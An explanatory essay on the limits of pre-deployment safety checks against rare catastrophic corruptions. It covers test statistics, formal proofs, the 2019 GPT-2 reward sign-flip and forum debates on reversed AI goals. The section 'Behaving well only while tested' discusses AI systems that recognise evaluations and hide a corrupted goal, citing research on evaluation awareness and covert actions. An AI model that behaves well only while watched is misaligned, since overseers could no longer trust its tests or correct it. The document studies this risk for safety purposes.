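# Can safety against rare catastrophic corruptions be verified once a system has passed its checks?

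## What a check before deployment can show

A sanity check is a test that engineers run before putting a system to use, to see that it behaves roughly as intended. Aircraft makers, chip factories, election authorities and AI laboratories depend on such checks. A check examines the system as it is on that day, and the system can change afterwards. A corruption is any unintended change to the system's stored data, computation or settings, whatever the cause. Many corruptions are harmless, but a few might do enormous harm. In 2020 a dispute began over whether a corruption could reverse an AI's goal after the AI had passed every test. The question is whether anyone can verify in advance that a system is safe against corruptions that are both rare and catastrophic.

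A Belgian election shows the problem on a small scale. On 18 May 2003, voters in Schaerbeek, in Brussels, recorded their choices on magnetic cards, and a PC in each polling station added up the votes at closing time. The interior ministry had approved the software on the advice of an outside firm. An expert panel appointed by the country's parliaments had analysed the source code and found nothing wrong, though it lacked the time to test the software in depth. Copies of the program from the polling stations the panel visited matched the reference version exactly.

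Late that evening, the results showed one candidate with more preference votes than the candidate's whole list had votes. A recount of the cards lowered the candidate's total by exactly 4,096. That number is 2 to the power 12, the value of the thirteenth binary digit in a counter, so a single digit changing from 0 to 1 would explain the whole error. The experts tested the PC, closed the polling station a second time and simulated votes for the same candidate, but could not reproduce the error. In *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003*, the Collège d'experts (2003) concluded that the cause was very probably a spontaneous bit flip in the PC's memory between the opening and the closing of the polling station. The Mail & Guardian later reported, in *Cosmic rays could mean fried chips* (2007), that technicians blamed cosmic rays, but the experts' account names no cause for the flip.

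No inspection of the software beforehand could have found this fault, because the fault did not exist yet. Officials caught it because the total was impossible. The counting program had no second tally to compare with the first. If the third digit had flipped instead of the thirteenth, the candidate would have gained four votes, and probably nobody would have noticed.

### Faults that can appear later

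The experts attributed the Schaerbeek error to a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call a flip caused by one particle a single-event upset. Such a flip can leave the chip undamaged, which would explain why the PC worked perfectly a few days later. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can detect or repair small numbers of flips.

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without raising an error signal. A processor might pass its factory tests, age for two years, and then begin to get certain multiplications wrong while the rest of the machine runs normally. A configuration error happens when someone gives a program a wrong setting, rule file, prompt or permission, even though the hardware works and the code hasn't changed. Operators adjust systems for as long as they use them, and every adjustment after the check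 can introduce such an error.

A design fault is present from the first day, so a check before deployment can in principle find it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) point out that hardware wears out, breaks and is damaged by its surroundings, while software does none of these things and contains its mistakes from the beginning. Whether a check will find a rare design fault depends on how much testing is feasible.

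### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers run a system n times and see no failure. Let p be the unknown chance of failure on each run, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A large p would make such a streak surprising, so the streak counts against large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out every value that would have produced the streak less than 5% of the time. The largest value left standing satisfies

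(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who have had no complications with an operation, provided that n is above 30. A surgeon with 300 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. The unrounded formula gives almost the same answers. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 clean trials for a bound of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

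For a machine that runs continuously, n counts hours instead of trials. Aviation authorities use a rate of one per billion hours for catastrophic failures. To support that rate, 3/n must equal one billionth, which requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, reached a similar figure with a different calculation. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait on average about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

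Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem. Developers can fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate to the rate of the finished program. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing faster than real time works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen months is enough. But a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so tests can barely run faster than normal operation. Redundancy, where several units do the same job, helps the calculation only if the units fail independently, and establishing that by experiment requires the same impossible test.

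Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked something closer to what a buyer wants to know. A system has run for T hours without failing; how long will it go on? For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the chance of a further t hours without failure as

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, a system therefore has an even chance of running cleanly for another thousand, but only a 1 in 11 chance of doing so for another ten thousand. An even chance of a billion clean hours requires observing a billion clean hours first. An observer who starts out more confident will calculate better odds, but those odds mostly reflect the initial confidence. For example, an observer who believes in a median life of a million hours after a thousand-hour test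 must have more or less believed in it before the test.

The developer's track record does not supply the missing evidence either. By a similar calculation, if a method has succeeded in all ten projects so far, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. That is encouraging for most purposes, but far too weak to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

It may still be possible to build very reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini cited the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argued that engineers who built a system that good would not know they had done so until it had been in use for a very long time.

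The claim has held up fairly well. Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts now concerned the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer is right. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, since what anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence. Some engineers they respected opposed assigning any probabilities to design faults and thought people would delude themselves with such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that arguing over which practices give more assurance already means arguing about probabilities. That seems right, although the probabilities remain just as hard to estimate.

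The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considered a test of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model, the size of the well-known AdvBench test suite. If the model gives no harmful answers, the result shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of about 14. For 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

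Kaur also found a way to get more evidence from each test. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The limit on sampling therefore affects testers who know how to look for failures much less than those who wait for failures to turn up. But even those who know how to look can only look for a weakness that the system already has.

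### Faults that arrive after the check

The calculations so far assume a constant failure rate. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli considered a rate that changes during the mission. Testers would then have to estimate a separate rate for each moment, each time putting the system into a state it might have reached by then. Since the constant case was already intractable, they thought it unrealistic to expect this one to be tractable.

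It helps to write the risk over a system's working life as two terms:

total risk = M + (L × S)

M is the chance that a fault is present at the check, escapes it and goes on to cause the catastrophe. L is the chance that a dangerous fault arises later. S is the chance that nothing stops such a later fault before it does its damage. (Adding the terms counts some cases twice, those in which both things happen, but with small numbers the difference is negligible.)

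In this example with invented figures, M is 1 in 1,000, L is 1 in 10,000, and S is 0.5, so half of the later faults get through. The table gives each risk as chances in 100,000.

| | M | L × S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Check a hundred times better | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Perfect check | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Check a hundred times better, and safeguards that stop 99 later faults in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

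The first improvement in checking is well worth making because it removes about 94% of the risk. Further checking can remove almost nothing more, and no amount of it can bring the total below 5 in 100,000 while L and S stay the same. Safeguards that act during use can bring it lower. *R-BED* makes a similar distinction, in which containment lowers the chance that a failure leads to harm but not the chance of the failure itself.

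Work done before deployment can partly address the second term as well. Engineers can inject faults on purpose to see whether the safeguards catch them, which tells them something about S. If later faults occur at a steady rate, a long test samples some of them directly, and the 3/n bound applies to them too. But no test before deployment samples the wear in a chip's fifth year or a setting that somebody changes later. Engineers can also repeat the check during the system's working life, so that a new fault has less time to do damage. Closer inspection of the system as it stands cannot bring the risk below the floor of 5 in 100,000, but engineers can lower the floor by other means.

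A formal proof does not depend on a sample of inputs, because it covers every input at once. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the C code does what the specification requires, and for some types of processor the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs. The seL4 project points out that a proof, unlike testing, can establish that there are no bugs. For the faults that it covers, a proof can bring M close to zero.

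The developers are equally plain about what they take for granted. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, on ARM processors, which they assume to be correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code, which the current proof leaves out;
- hardware that works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions and has suffered no tampering;
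- devices that can write to memory directly, which must be absent or must not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.

If the hardware is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes memory, then in the developers' words "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply". The proof is still logically valid, but the real machine no longer matches the one it describes. The last item on the list also makes configuration errors possible, because an administrator who installs an unverified driver for such a device can break an assumption of the proof without changing the kernel.

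The developers reasonably do not regard these assumptions as a weakness. A short, explicit list is far easier to examine than many thousands of lines of code, and it can be shortened. *seL4*, in *Communications of the ACM*, still assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work on the binary code removed that assumption. The developers argue that verification could in theory cover the assembly and start-up code as well, but some assumption about the physical world will always remain. Littlewood and Strigini likewise observed that proofs in general apply to a formal description of a product, not to the product itself. A proof can therefore do a great deal about M but cannot remove L × S.

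### When the safety argument is itself mistaken

The figures in the table depend on an argument: that these are the right terms, that nobody has overlooked a kind of fault, that the arithmetic is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for the probability of a catastrophe that allows for the chance that such an argument is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

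P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The product of those two is one in a million, so the true estimate is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

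The effect is smaller for less extreme claims, but still present. The total in the table is 6 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis missed something important, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, this adds 10 in 100,000. The total rises to about 16 in 100,000, and more than half of it comes from the chance that the analysis missed something.

Ord and colleagues thought one in a thousand was probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. They cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In one case, a data-processing mistake reversed the handedness of molecules and led to the retraction of five prominent papers on protein structure. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years on a safety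 report with a significant flaw before two outside researchers noticed it. The estimated risk was still tiny after the flaw was corrected.

Extra uncertainty might raise or lower an ordinary probability estimate. When the report's figure is one in a billion, however, the correction raises it, because almost any value for the flawed case is higher. The harder problem is that hardly anyone knows the value of P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted this. Their formula is more useful for showing that a claim of one in a billion needs exceptional support than for producing a replacement figure.

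A second safety argument, independent of the first, reduces the chance that both fail together. The physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could produce dangerous black holes used three arguments in sequence, each of which matters only if the ones before it are wrong. Independence is difficult to achieve because two safety arguments that both depend on working hardware can fail from the same fault.

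## The reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019 and the argument it started

A sign error replaces a plus with a minus, so that a system pursues the opposite of its intended goal. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI made one while training a language model to write cheerful text, and went to sleep with the training still running. By the time it finished, the model continued every opening, however innocent, with sexually explicit text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the episode in one paragraph near the end, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats that paragraph almost word for word.

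By the summer of 2020, people on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, were debating whether the same mistake could turn a far more powerful system against humanity. Several of their arguments depend on how the training worked and which signs changed.

### How the training worked

GPT-2 continues text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ziegler and colleagues took a version with 774 million parameters and first trained it further on a large collection of books. For the cheerfulness task, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote the next 24.

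Labellers hired through the company Scale AI saw an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score any continuation. GPT-2 then wrote about 2 million continuations, and after each batch the training program adjusted it to make high-scoring text more likely. When the signs were right, 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce a model whose text labellers preferred to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time.

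A language model that pursues the score alone soon stops writing language. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this in a related experiment, one continuation included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text. Training maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the excerpt, y the continuation and r the score from the reward model. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y after x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training. The logarithm is large when the new model is much more likely than the original to write y. Its average over the new model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets how heavily this drift is penalised. Labellers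 judged only the mood of a continuation, so the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Which signs changed

The error arose during a refactor, a reorganisation of code that is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged. The objective has two terms, so their signs can be combined in four ways.

| Training maximises | Pushes the score | Pushes the text | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
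| r − β × drift (as intended) | up | toward ordinary language | fluent and cheerful |
| −r + β × drift (everything reversed) | down | away from ordinary language | gibberish |
| r + β × drift (only the penalty reversed) | up | away from ordinary language | gibberish |
| −r − β × drift (only the score reversed) | down | toward ordinary language | fluent text of the worst-rated kind |

The last row matches what happened. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the penalty. This makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Reversing all of R gives the second row, and reversing the penalty again restores its original sign, so only the score stays reversed. If "the reward" meant r alone, flipping the penalty as well would have produced incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues did not print the faulty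 code, so this reading is an inference, but it is the one that fits their result.

Reversing the penalty produces gibberish because it rewards the model for writing what the original model would not have written, and this bonus can be very large. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step. A continuation has 24 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257^24, the natural logarithm of which is about −260. A model that always produced that continuation would receive a bonus of at least 260β, which is 26 when β is 0.1, the value the team used for one of its summarising tasks. The team had scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so the bonus would far outweigh them whatever their sign.

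If the penalty stays intact, however, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). Reversing the score changes the exponent to −r/β and leaves ρ unchanged. The next table shows the effect on four kinds of text, using invented scores and probabilities and a β of 0.25.

| Continuation | Score | Original model | Trained as intended | Trained with the bug |
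|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +1 | 50% | 99.97% | 0.0001% |
| Gloomy | −1 | 49.9% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Sexually explicit | −4 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 99.7% |
| Gibberish | −4 | 1 in a billion | almost 0 | 1 in a million |

In this example, labellers dislike gibberish as much as explicit text, but the bug produces hardly any gibberish because the original model almost never wrote it. Explicit text goes from one continuation in a thousand to nearly all of them. So the bad result required three things to work properly: a reward model that had learned what labellers hated, a penalty that preserved fluent English, and a training method that could find the extreme of the reward.

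Sign errors are easy to make. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues printed for training the reward model is missing a minus sign. They call it a loss, which training minimizes, but the expression is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labellers' choice, which training should maximize. The error was presumably only in the write-up, since the published models behave as intended. In LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread—August 2020* (2020), one commenter was alarmed that loss functions, which measure how bad an outcome is, have exactly the same form as utility functions, which measure how good it is. Both take an outcome and return a number, so software that checks only the form of its inputs will accept either one in place of the other.

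### Why nobody stopped the run

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord on a Toyota assembly line, which workers can pull to halt production when they see a fault. It would have let any labeller stop the training.

The suggestion implies that labellers were seeing the model's output during the run. In one version of the method, the system did keep sending them new text, and it retrained the reward model on their answers, 19 times over a full run. If the faulty run worked this way, honest labelling could not have corrected it. Whenever labellers preferred milder text to explicit text, the reward model would have learned to score explicit text lower, and the reversed objective would have rewarded the language model more for writing it.

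Throughout a run, the same system collected comparisons between the new model's text and the original model's. A model that wrote only explicit text would have lost nearly all of them. A rule that halted training whenever the new model won fewer than, say, a third of its last hundred comparisons would probably have caught the fault even with no one awake. OpenAI put the usual delay between producing a sample and receiving its label at about 30 minutes, so training could have stopped the same night.

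In the simpler version of the method, a cord would be useless because labellers finish before training starts and never see how the model changes. Even with live labelling, a labeller might not pull it. The instructions mentioned that explicit text might turn up, and a freelancer who sees only a handful of examples cannot tell that the model now writes nothing else.

### Would anyone miss so crude an error?

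Anyone who read a page of output could see the OpenAI fault. One participant in the August 2020 thread therefore argued that the developers of a powerful AI would catch a reversed goal before deployment. The error would have to get past every checking tool and go unnoticed during training, and real-world failures that go undetected are usually subtler than a system doing the exact opposite of its job. The participant considered a reversal after deployment the serious danger, and hoped that designers could find goals that would be less disastrous when reversed.

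Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had given an example of a later reversal. Many systems keep learning while in use. A programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false database entry and forgets to update one of the programs that read it. Suppose "true" used to mean that a customer had complained and now means that the customer was satisfied. A learning system that still loses points for every "true" will start to drive customers away, although nobody has changed its code.

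Gwern did not accept that earlier errors were under control either. Gwern wrote that updates and changes of settings take up most of a system's operating life and account for a large share of major failures at cloud companies, a claim that can be checked against outage records. An error can also act too fast for anyone to notice. Gwern recalled that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had trained in about two hours, and imagined somebody with a larger cluster committing a change and going to the bathroom. Many organisations have checking tools, careful developers and automated tests, but each sometimes fails, and disasters happen when they fail together.

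The other side replied that this particular error is easier to spot than most. That is true for a person reading the output, but many checks measure something else. In 2019, a graph of the quantity that training was maximising would have risen all night, because the model was getting steadily better at the wrong task. An automatic test that used the same reversed score would also have passed. If five independent checks each miss one reversal in a hundred, all five will miss only one in 10 billion, but if they all take the score from the same faulty line of code, they are no better than one. The case for early detection is therefore strong only where at least one check bypasses the reward calculation, for example by having someone read a sample of the text.

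### Danger during training

Another participant thought the attention to deployment was misplaced, because a system learns most and has the most computing power during training, and will first become capable enough to be dangerous then. Checks on the finished product could come too late. Computing time is also expensive, so developers usually won't pause training runs while they sleep. The participant thought it had been reasonable for OpenAI to leave GPT-2 unattended, since the risk was low, and didn't see this as much evidence of what the company would do in future. The reply was that a project as important as training a potentially dangerous system would have people watching day and night.

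AI agents could do some of this monitoring. They do not need to sleep, and the 2019 fault would surely be among the easier ones to catch. If the agents were reliable, the example of the sleeping researchers would be much less persuasive.

But no agent will catch everything. If two agents each independently missed one fault in five, 4% of faults would get past both. Two copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, because they will tend to overlook the same faults. A run with a reversed reward will also look healthy to an agent that watches only the graph of the objective.

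### Behaving well only while tested

A capable system with a reversed goal might also hide it. One commenter described developers who test a system and assume it will behave the same way in use. The system realizes it is being tested, predicts that its judges would object to its real goal, and behaves well until the test is over. The commenter added that a headline saying AI turns out well regardless of the sign of its goal would be very bad news.

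Developers could deliberately reverse the sign of the reward in a contained copy of the system and put the copy through their normal tests. If it passes, the tests cannot detect a reversed goal, and a pass by the real system is little evidence that its own goal is not reversed.

The participant who expected early detection had discussed the idea of a hidden reversal with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and concluded that it was plausible only if the system was already capable enough to think of hiding when the error occurred. An earlier LessWrong discussion gives the reasoning. Learning to deceive takes time, so a system that starts from nothing with a reversed goal would misbehave in obvious ways long before it could hide its misbehavior. The exception would be a system that had its abilities before anyone gave it a goal, and the commenter who made the point did not expect developers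 to build AI that way.

The exception now looks closer to normal practice. GPT-2 could already write fluent English when its reward training began, and developers have since trained far more capable models in the same order, with general knowledge first and rewards afterwards. These models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Recognition also affects behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert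 actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated.

Neither experiment involved a model with a reversed goal, and hiding one during training would still be difficult. To seem normal, the 2019 model would have had to write cheerful text, which the reversed objective would have penalized every time. Only a model willing to give up immediate reward for something later would keep writing it. That pressure ends with training. If a corruption reverses the goal of a finished model, nothing pushes the model to reveal the change, and it may already be able to tell a test from real use. Repeating the check while the system is in use helps against most later faults but would help less against this one.

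### Do most sign errors merely break a system?

A program contains many signs, but few of them would reverse its whole goal if flipped. A long comment in the August 2020 thread argued that most sign errors would therefore correct themselves or end in "paperclipping". The term comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and here it means an AI destroying humanity in pursuit of something worthless. The discussion was about a worse outcome, in which an AI keeps people alive in order to make them suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose work the participants were discussing, calls an outcome worse than extinction a hyperexistential catastrophe.

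The commenter compared the problem to ranking comments on a forum. Reversing the sort order puts the worst-rated comments at the top, while making each upvote subtract a point puts comments with no votes there, which is odd but harmless. Similarly, many learning systems earn a small bonus for trying new strategies. If the sign of that bonus were reversed, the system would avoid anything new and probably never learn to do much.

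A related argument holds that an AI can only bring about what people hate most if it has an accurate picture of what they value. If that picture is poor, reversing the AI's goal produces some other strange goal. In the earlier discussion, one person concluded that the probability of the worst outcome was close to zero, since a system would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit.

The person who had raised the question cited GPT-2, where the one sign that mattered had flipped while the rest of the system kept working. The reply was that GPT-2 was far from perfect and its output far from the worst imaginable. Both points are fair, and explicit text was the worst output only by the standard given to the labellers. But the incident shows that "everything else must work" is weak reassurance, because developers spend their time making everything else work. As reward models and training methods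 improve, a reversed score will come closer to producing the real opposite of what people want. The argument that many signs are harmless still holds, since having many of them lowers the chance that a random error hits the wrong place, but it helps less if a few places remain where a single error is enough.

The person who wrote the long comment expected developers to protect those few places so well that even saboteurs on the team could not reverse the goal. The commenter also argued that anybody who needs to change such an AI after turning it on has already lost. Companies routinely change the settings of AI systems in use, so never needing to make changes is a demanding condition.

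### One in a million, or one in 30,000

Two participants in the earlier discussion gave numerical estimates of the danger. One had accidentally trained systems on reversed objectives many times, and each time the system failed to learn. This participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of the intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The participant expected people to see that something was wrong and switch it off, and believed that this had happened at OpenAI in 2019, although the researchers there noticed the problem only after training had finished. The participant was more worried about an AI that already knows a great deal and is then given a goal written as a program, which it interprets literally, but seriously doubted that AI would develop that way.

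The other participant's initial estimate was about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but the argument about switching off persuaded them to lower it to about 1 in 30,000. They still worried that an important AI might learn faster than expected, the people in charge might be grossly negligent, a system might never go through a stage of being both misaligned and stupid, or bad luck might keep anyone from noticing.

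The two figures measure different things. The lower one is the chance that people would fail to notice a reversal in time, assuming one happens. The higher one covers the whole sequence of events, including whether a reversal happens. If both measured the same thing, they would differ by more than the current factor of 33. The lower figure also applies only to an AI that starts from nothing, and even GPT-2 did not.

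Neither number is based on a count of cases. By the 3/n rule, supporting a figure of one in a million would take about 3 million reversed training runs without a catastrophe, all on systems similar to the one in question. The first participant said the estimate stopped at one in a million because very small probabilities are strange and call for caution. Ord and colleagues' formula gives a better reason for caution, which is that the argument about noticing in time might be wrong.

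The participants then disagreed about how to act on such estimates. One suggested that even one in a million was far too high for an outcome this bad, especially as prevention seemed easy. The participant who had given the lower estimate objected that this was Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless the victim hands over a few dollars. The harm is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. This participant would also give the mugger's story a probability of about one in a million, because hardly anyone can make a million judgments of that sort and be wrong only once. They would still refuse to pay.

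Another commenter thought the comparison misleading. People refuse to pay muggers partly because paying attracts more threats, but nobody is making a threat in the case of a programming error. The author replied that people also refuse to act on religious promises of infinite reward, where there is no mugger. A defender of the higher level of concern said their estimate of one in a million did not come from discomfort with smaller numbers. They pointed out that a reversal had already happened at a major AI company, and thought greater care in future might reduce the chance by a factor of ten or so.

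This side wanted developers to take more care with code, perhaps by spending an extra hour reading it before training started. The person who gave the lower estimate expected sign errors to happen again, without much effect on the world, and did not object to developers checking their own code. The objection was to trying to persuade everyone else to do so. Most machine-learning researchers who heard warnings about reversed goals, this person argued, would conclude that people who worry about AI are crazy, and this would do more harm than the checking did good, even if the risk really were 1 in 30,000. That is a reasonable objection to a public campaign, but a developer can still read the changed lines and a page of the model's output before leaving a run overnight. A reversed sign ruins the run in any case, so the check is worth an hour at either estimate.

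## Goals designed so that a sign error does not produce the worst outcome

More code review can catch a sign error that a programmer has already made, but not one that occurs after the review. Anirandis, a LessWrong user who raised the problem repeatedly in 2020, therefore wanted a protection that works whatever causes the reversal. The AI would have a goal whose exact opposite might be as bad as extinction, but no worse.

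Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, had already proposed that designers keep an AI's design far from any design that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe. Two designs are close in this sense if one simple accident turns the first into the second. Suppose that an AI contains an exact value function V, which scores every possible outcome by how good it really is. To maximise V, the AI predicts the results of its plans and picks the plan with the highest score. An AI that maximises −V differs only by a minus sign, but it picks the plan whose predicted outcome has the lowest V.

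Yudkowsky also saw a danger of extortion in the same design. An AI that knows the lowest point of V knows which threat would move it most, so an extortionist has a reason to make that threat.

Yudkowsky thought designers should stay well clear of goals that would lead an AI to keep people alive and suffering, because few goals would do this and the harm would be enormous. Such a goal would have to single out suffering, whereas most goals that an AI might end up with would only kill people. He did not ask for the same distance from ordinary extinction, because he thought it unattainable. Anything powerful enough to save the world is a few removed limits away from something that destroys it. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is also very close to one that gives −34, and engineers try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other.

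### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

Yudkowsky first considered a patch. Designers add a second term to the goal, so that the AI maximises

U = V + W

Under W, the worst possible event is an arbitrary and harmless one, for example the appearance on a piece of paper of a particular long string of characters that nobody would write by chance. As long as the AI works properly, it avoids writing the string without giving up anything else. If a cosmic ray reverses the goal, the AI turns the universe into as many copies of this paper as possible. Everyone dies, but the AI has no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer.

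The next table uses invented scores, with extinction set to zero. The last four columns show what the AI maximises when the signs are right and after each of three errors.

| Outcome | V | W | V + W (as intended) | −V − W (all reversed) | −V + W (only V reversed) | V − W (only W reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
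| Worse than extinction | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Marked paper everywhere | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| The AI chooses | | | flourishing | marked paper | worse than extinction | marked paper |

When the whole sum reverses, the decoy works because 10,000 is greater than 1,000. This requires W to give the paper a lower value than V gives any outcome. If W were −500, the reversed AI would compare 500 with 1,000 and choose the worst outcome. The designers therefore need some idea of how bad the worst outcome within the AI's reach is, and must set W lower than that.

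The patch fails completely if V alone reverses. Anirandis raised this objection in 2020, asking how to rule out a local error that leaves the decoy's sign untouched. The 2019 fault at OpenAI was of this kind, since the goal was a sum of two terms and only one was reversed. If designers put the decoy inside V, for instance by training a reward model to score it below torture, both would reverse together. The patch would still fail if an error reversed only the part of the reward model that scores suffering.

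The last column shows a drawback of the patch. If the sign of W is reversed, the AI covers the world in paper, a risk that an AI without W does not have. By adding W, the designers accept an extra risk of extinction to reduce the risk of something worse.

### Why the AI would remove it

Yudkowsky himself rejected the patch for a different reason. The goal is not what he calls reflectively consistent, meaning that an AI with this goal would choose not to keep it. Nobody would have a motive to write the string if W didn't make it matter, so the marked paper can appear in only two ways, through a reversal of the AI's own goal or through a threat from someone who knows about W. Both depend on W, so the easiest way for the AI to prevent the marked paper is to leave W out of the next version of itself.

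In the table, a reversal with W in place leads to an outcome that scores −10,000 by the AI's original goal, compared with −1,000 without W. An AI that sincerely maximises V + W would therefore rather have its reversed successor torture people than write on paper. Different numbers can't fix this, because the decoy has to rank below torture to work.

In his amended version, W singles out a kind of event that people do not care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Now W has some ordinary work to do, and removing it has a cost. The designers must also choose the weight so that the AI spends only a little effort on prevention. Suppose that a single occurrence cost 10,000 points. Flourishing with a 1% chance of the event would then be worth

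0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1

and the AI would prefer certain extinction, which is worth 0.

A penalty for each occurrence avoids this. Let W subtract one point every time the event happens, and suppose that it would happen once by itself, while a reversed AI could make it happen 10,000 times. The working AI will give up at most one point of V to prevent the natural occurrence, and a reversed AI will still prefer the decoy to torture. Let p be the chance of a reversal. If the AI removes W from its successor, it loses one point, because nothing prevents the natural occurrence. If it keeps W, a reversal costs it 9,000 points more than it otherwise would. It keeps W only if

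9,000 × p < 1

which means a chance of reversal below 1 in 9,000. Under these assumptions the AI keeps the decoy only when a reversal is already fairly unlikely. That is still useful, since 1 in 9,000 is far too high a risk for an outcome this bad. But the amendment does nothing about a reversal of V alone.

### Making both directions good

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving an AI goals that produce a good outcome whether it maximises or minimises them. The suggestion appeared on LessWrong in 2020 as a quotation from a Facebook discussion.

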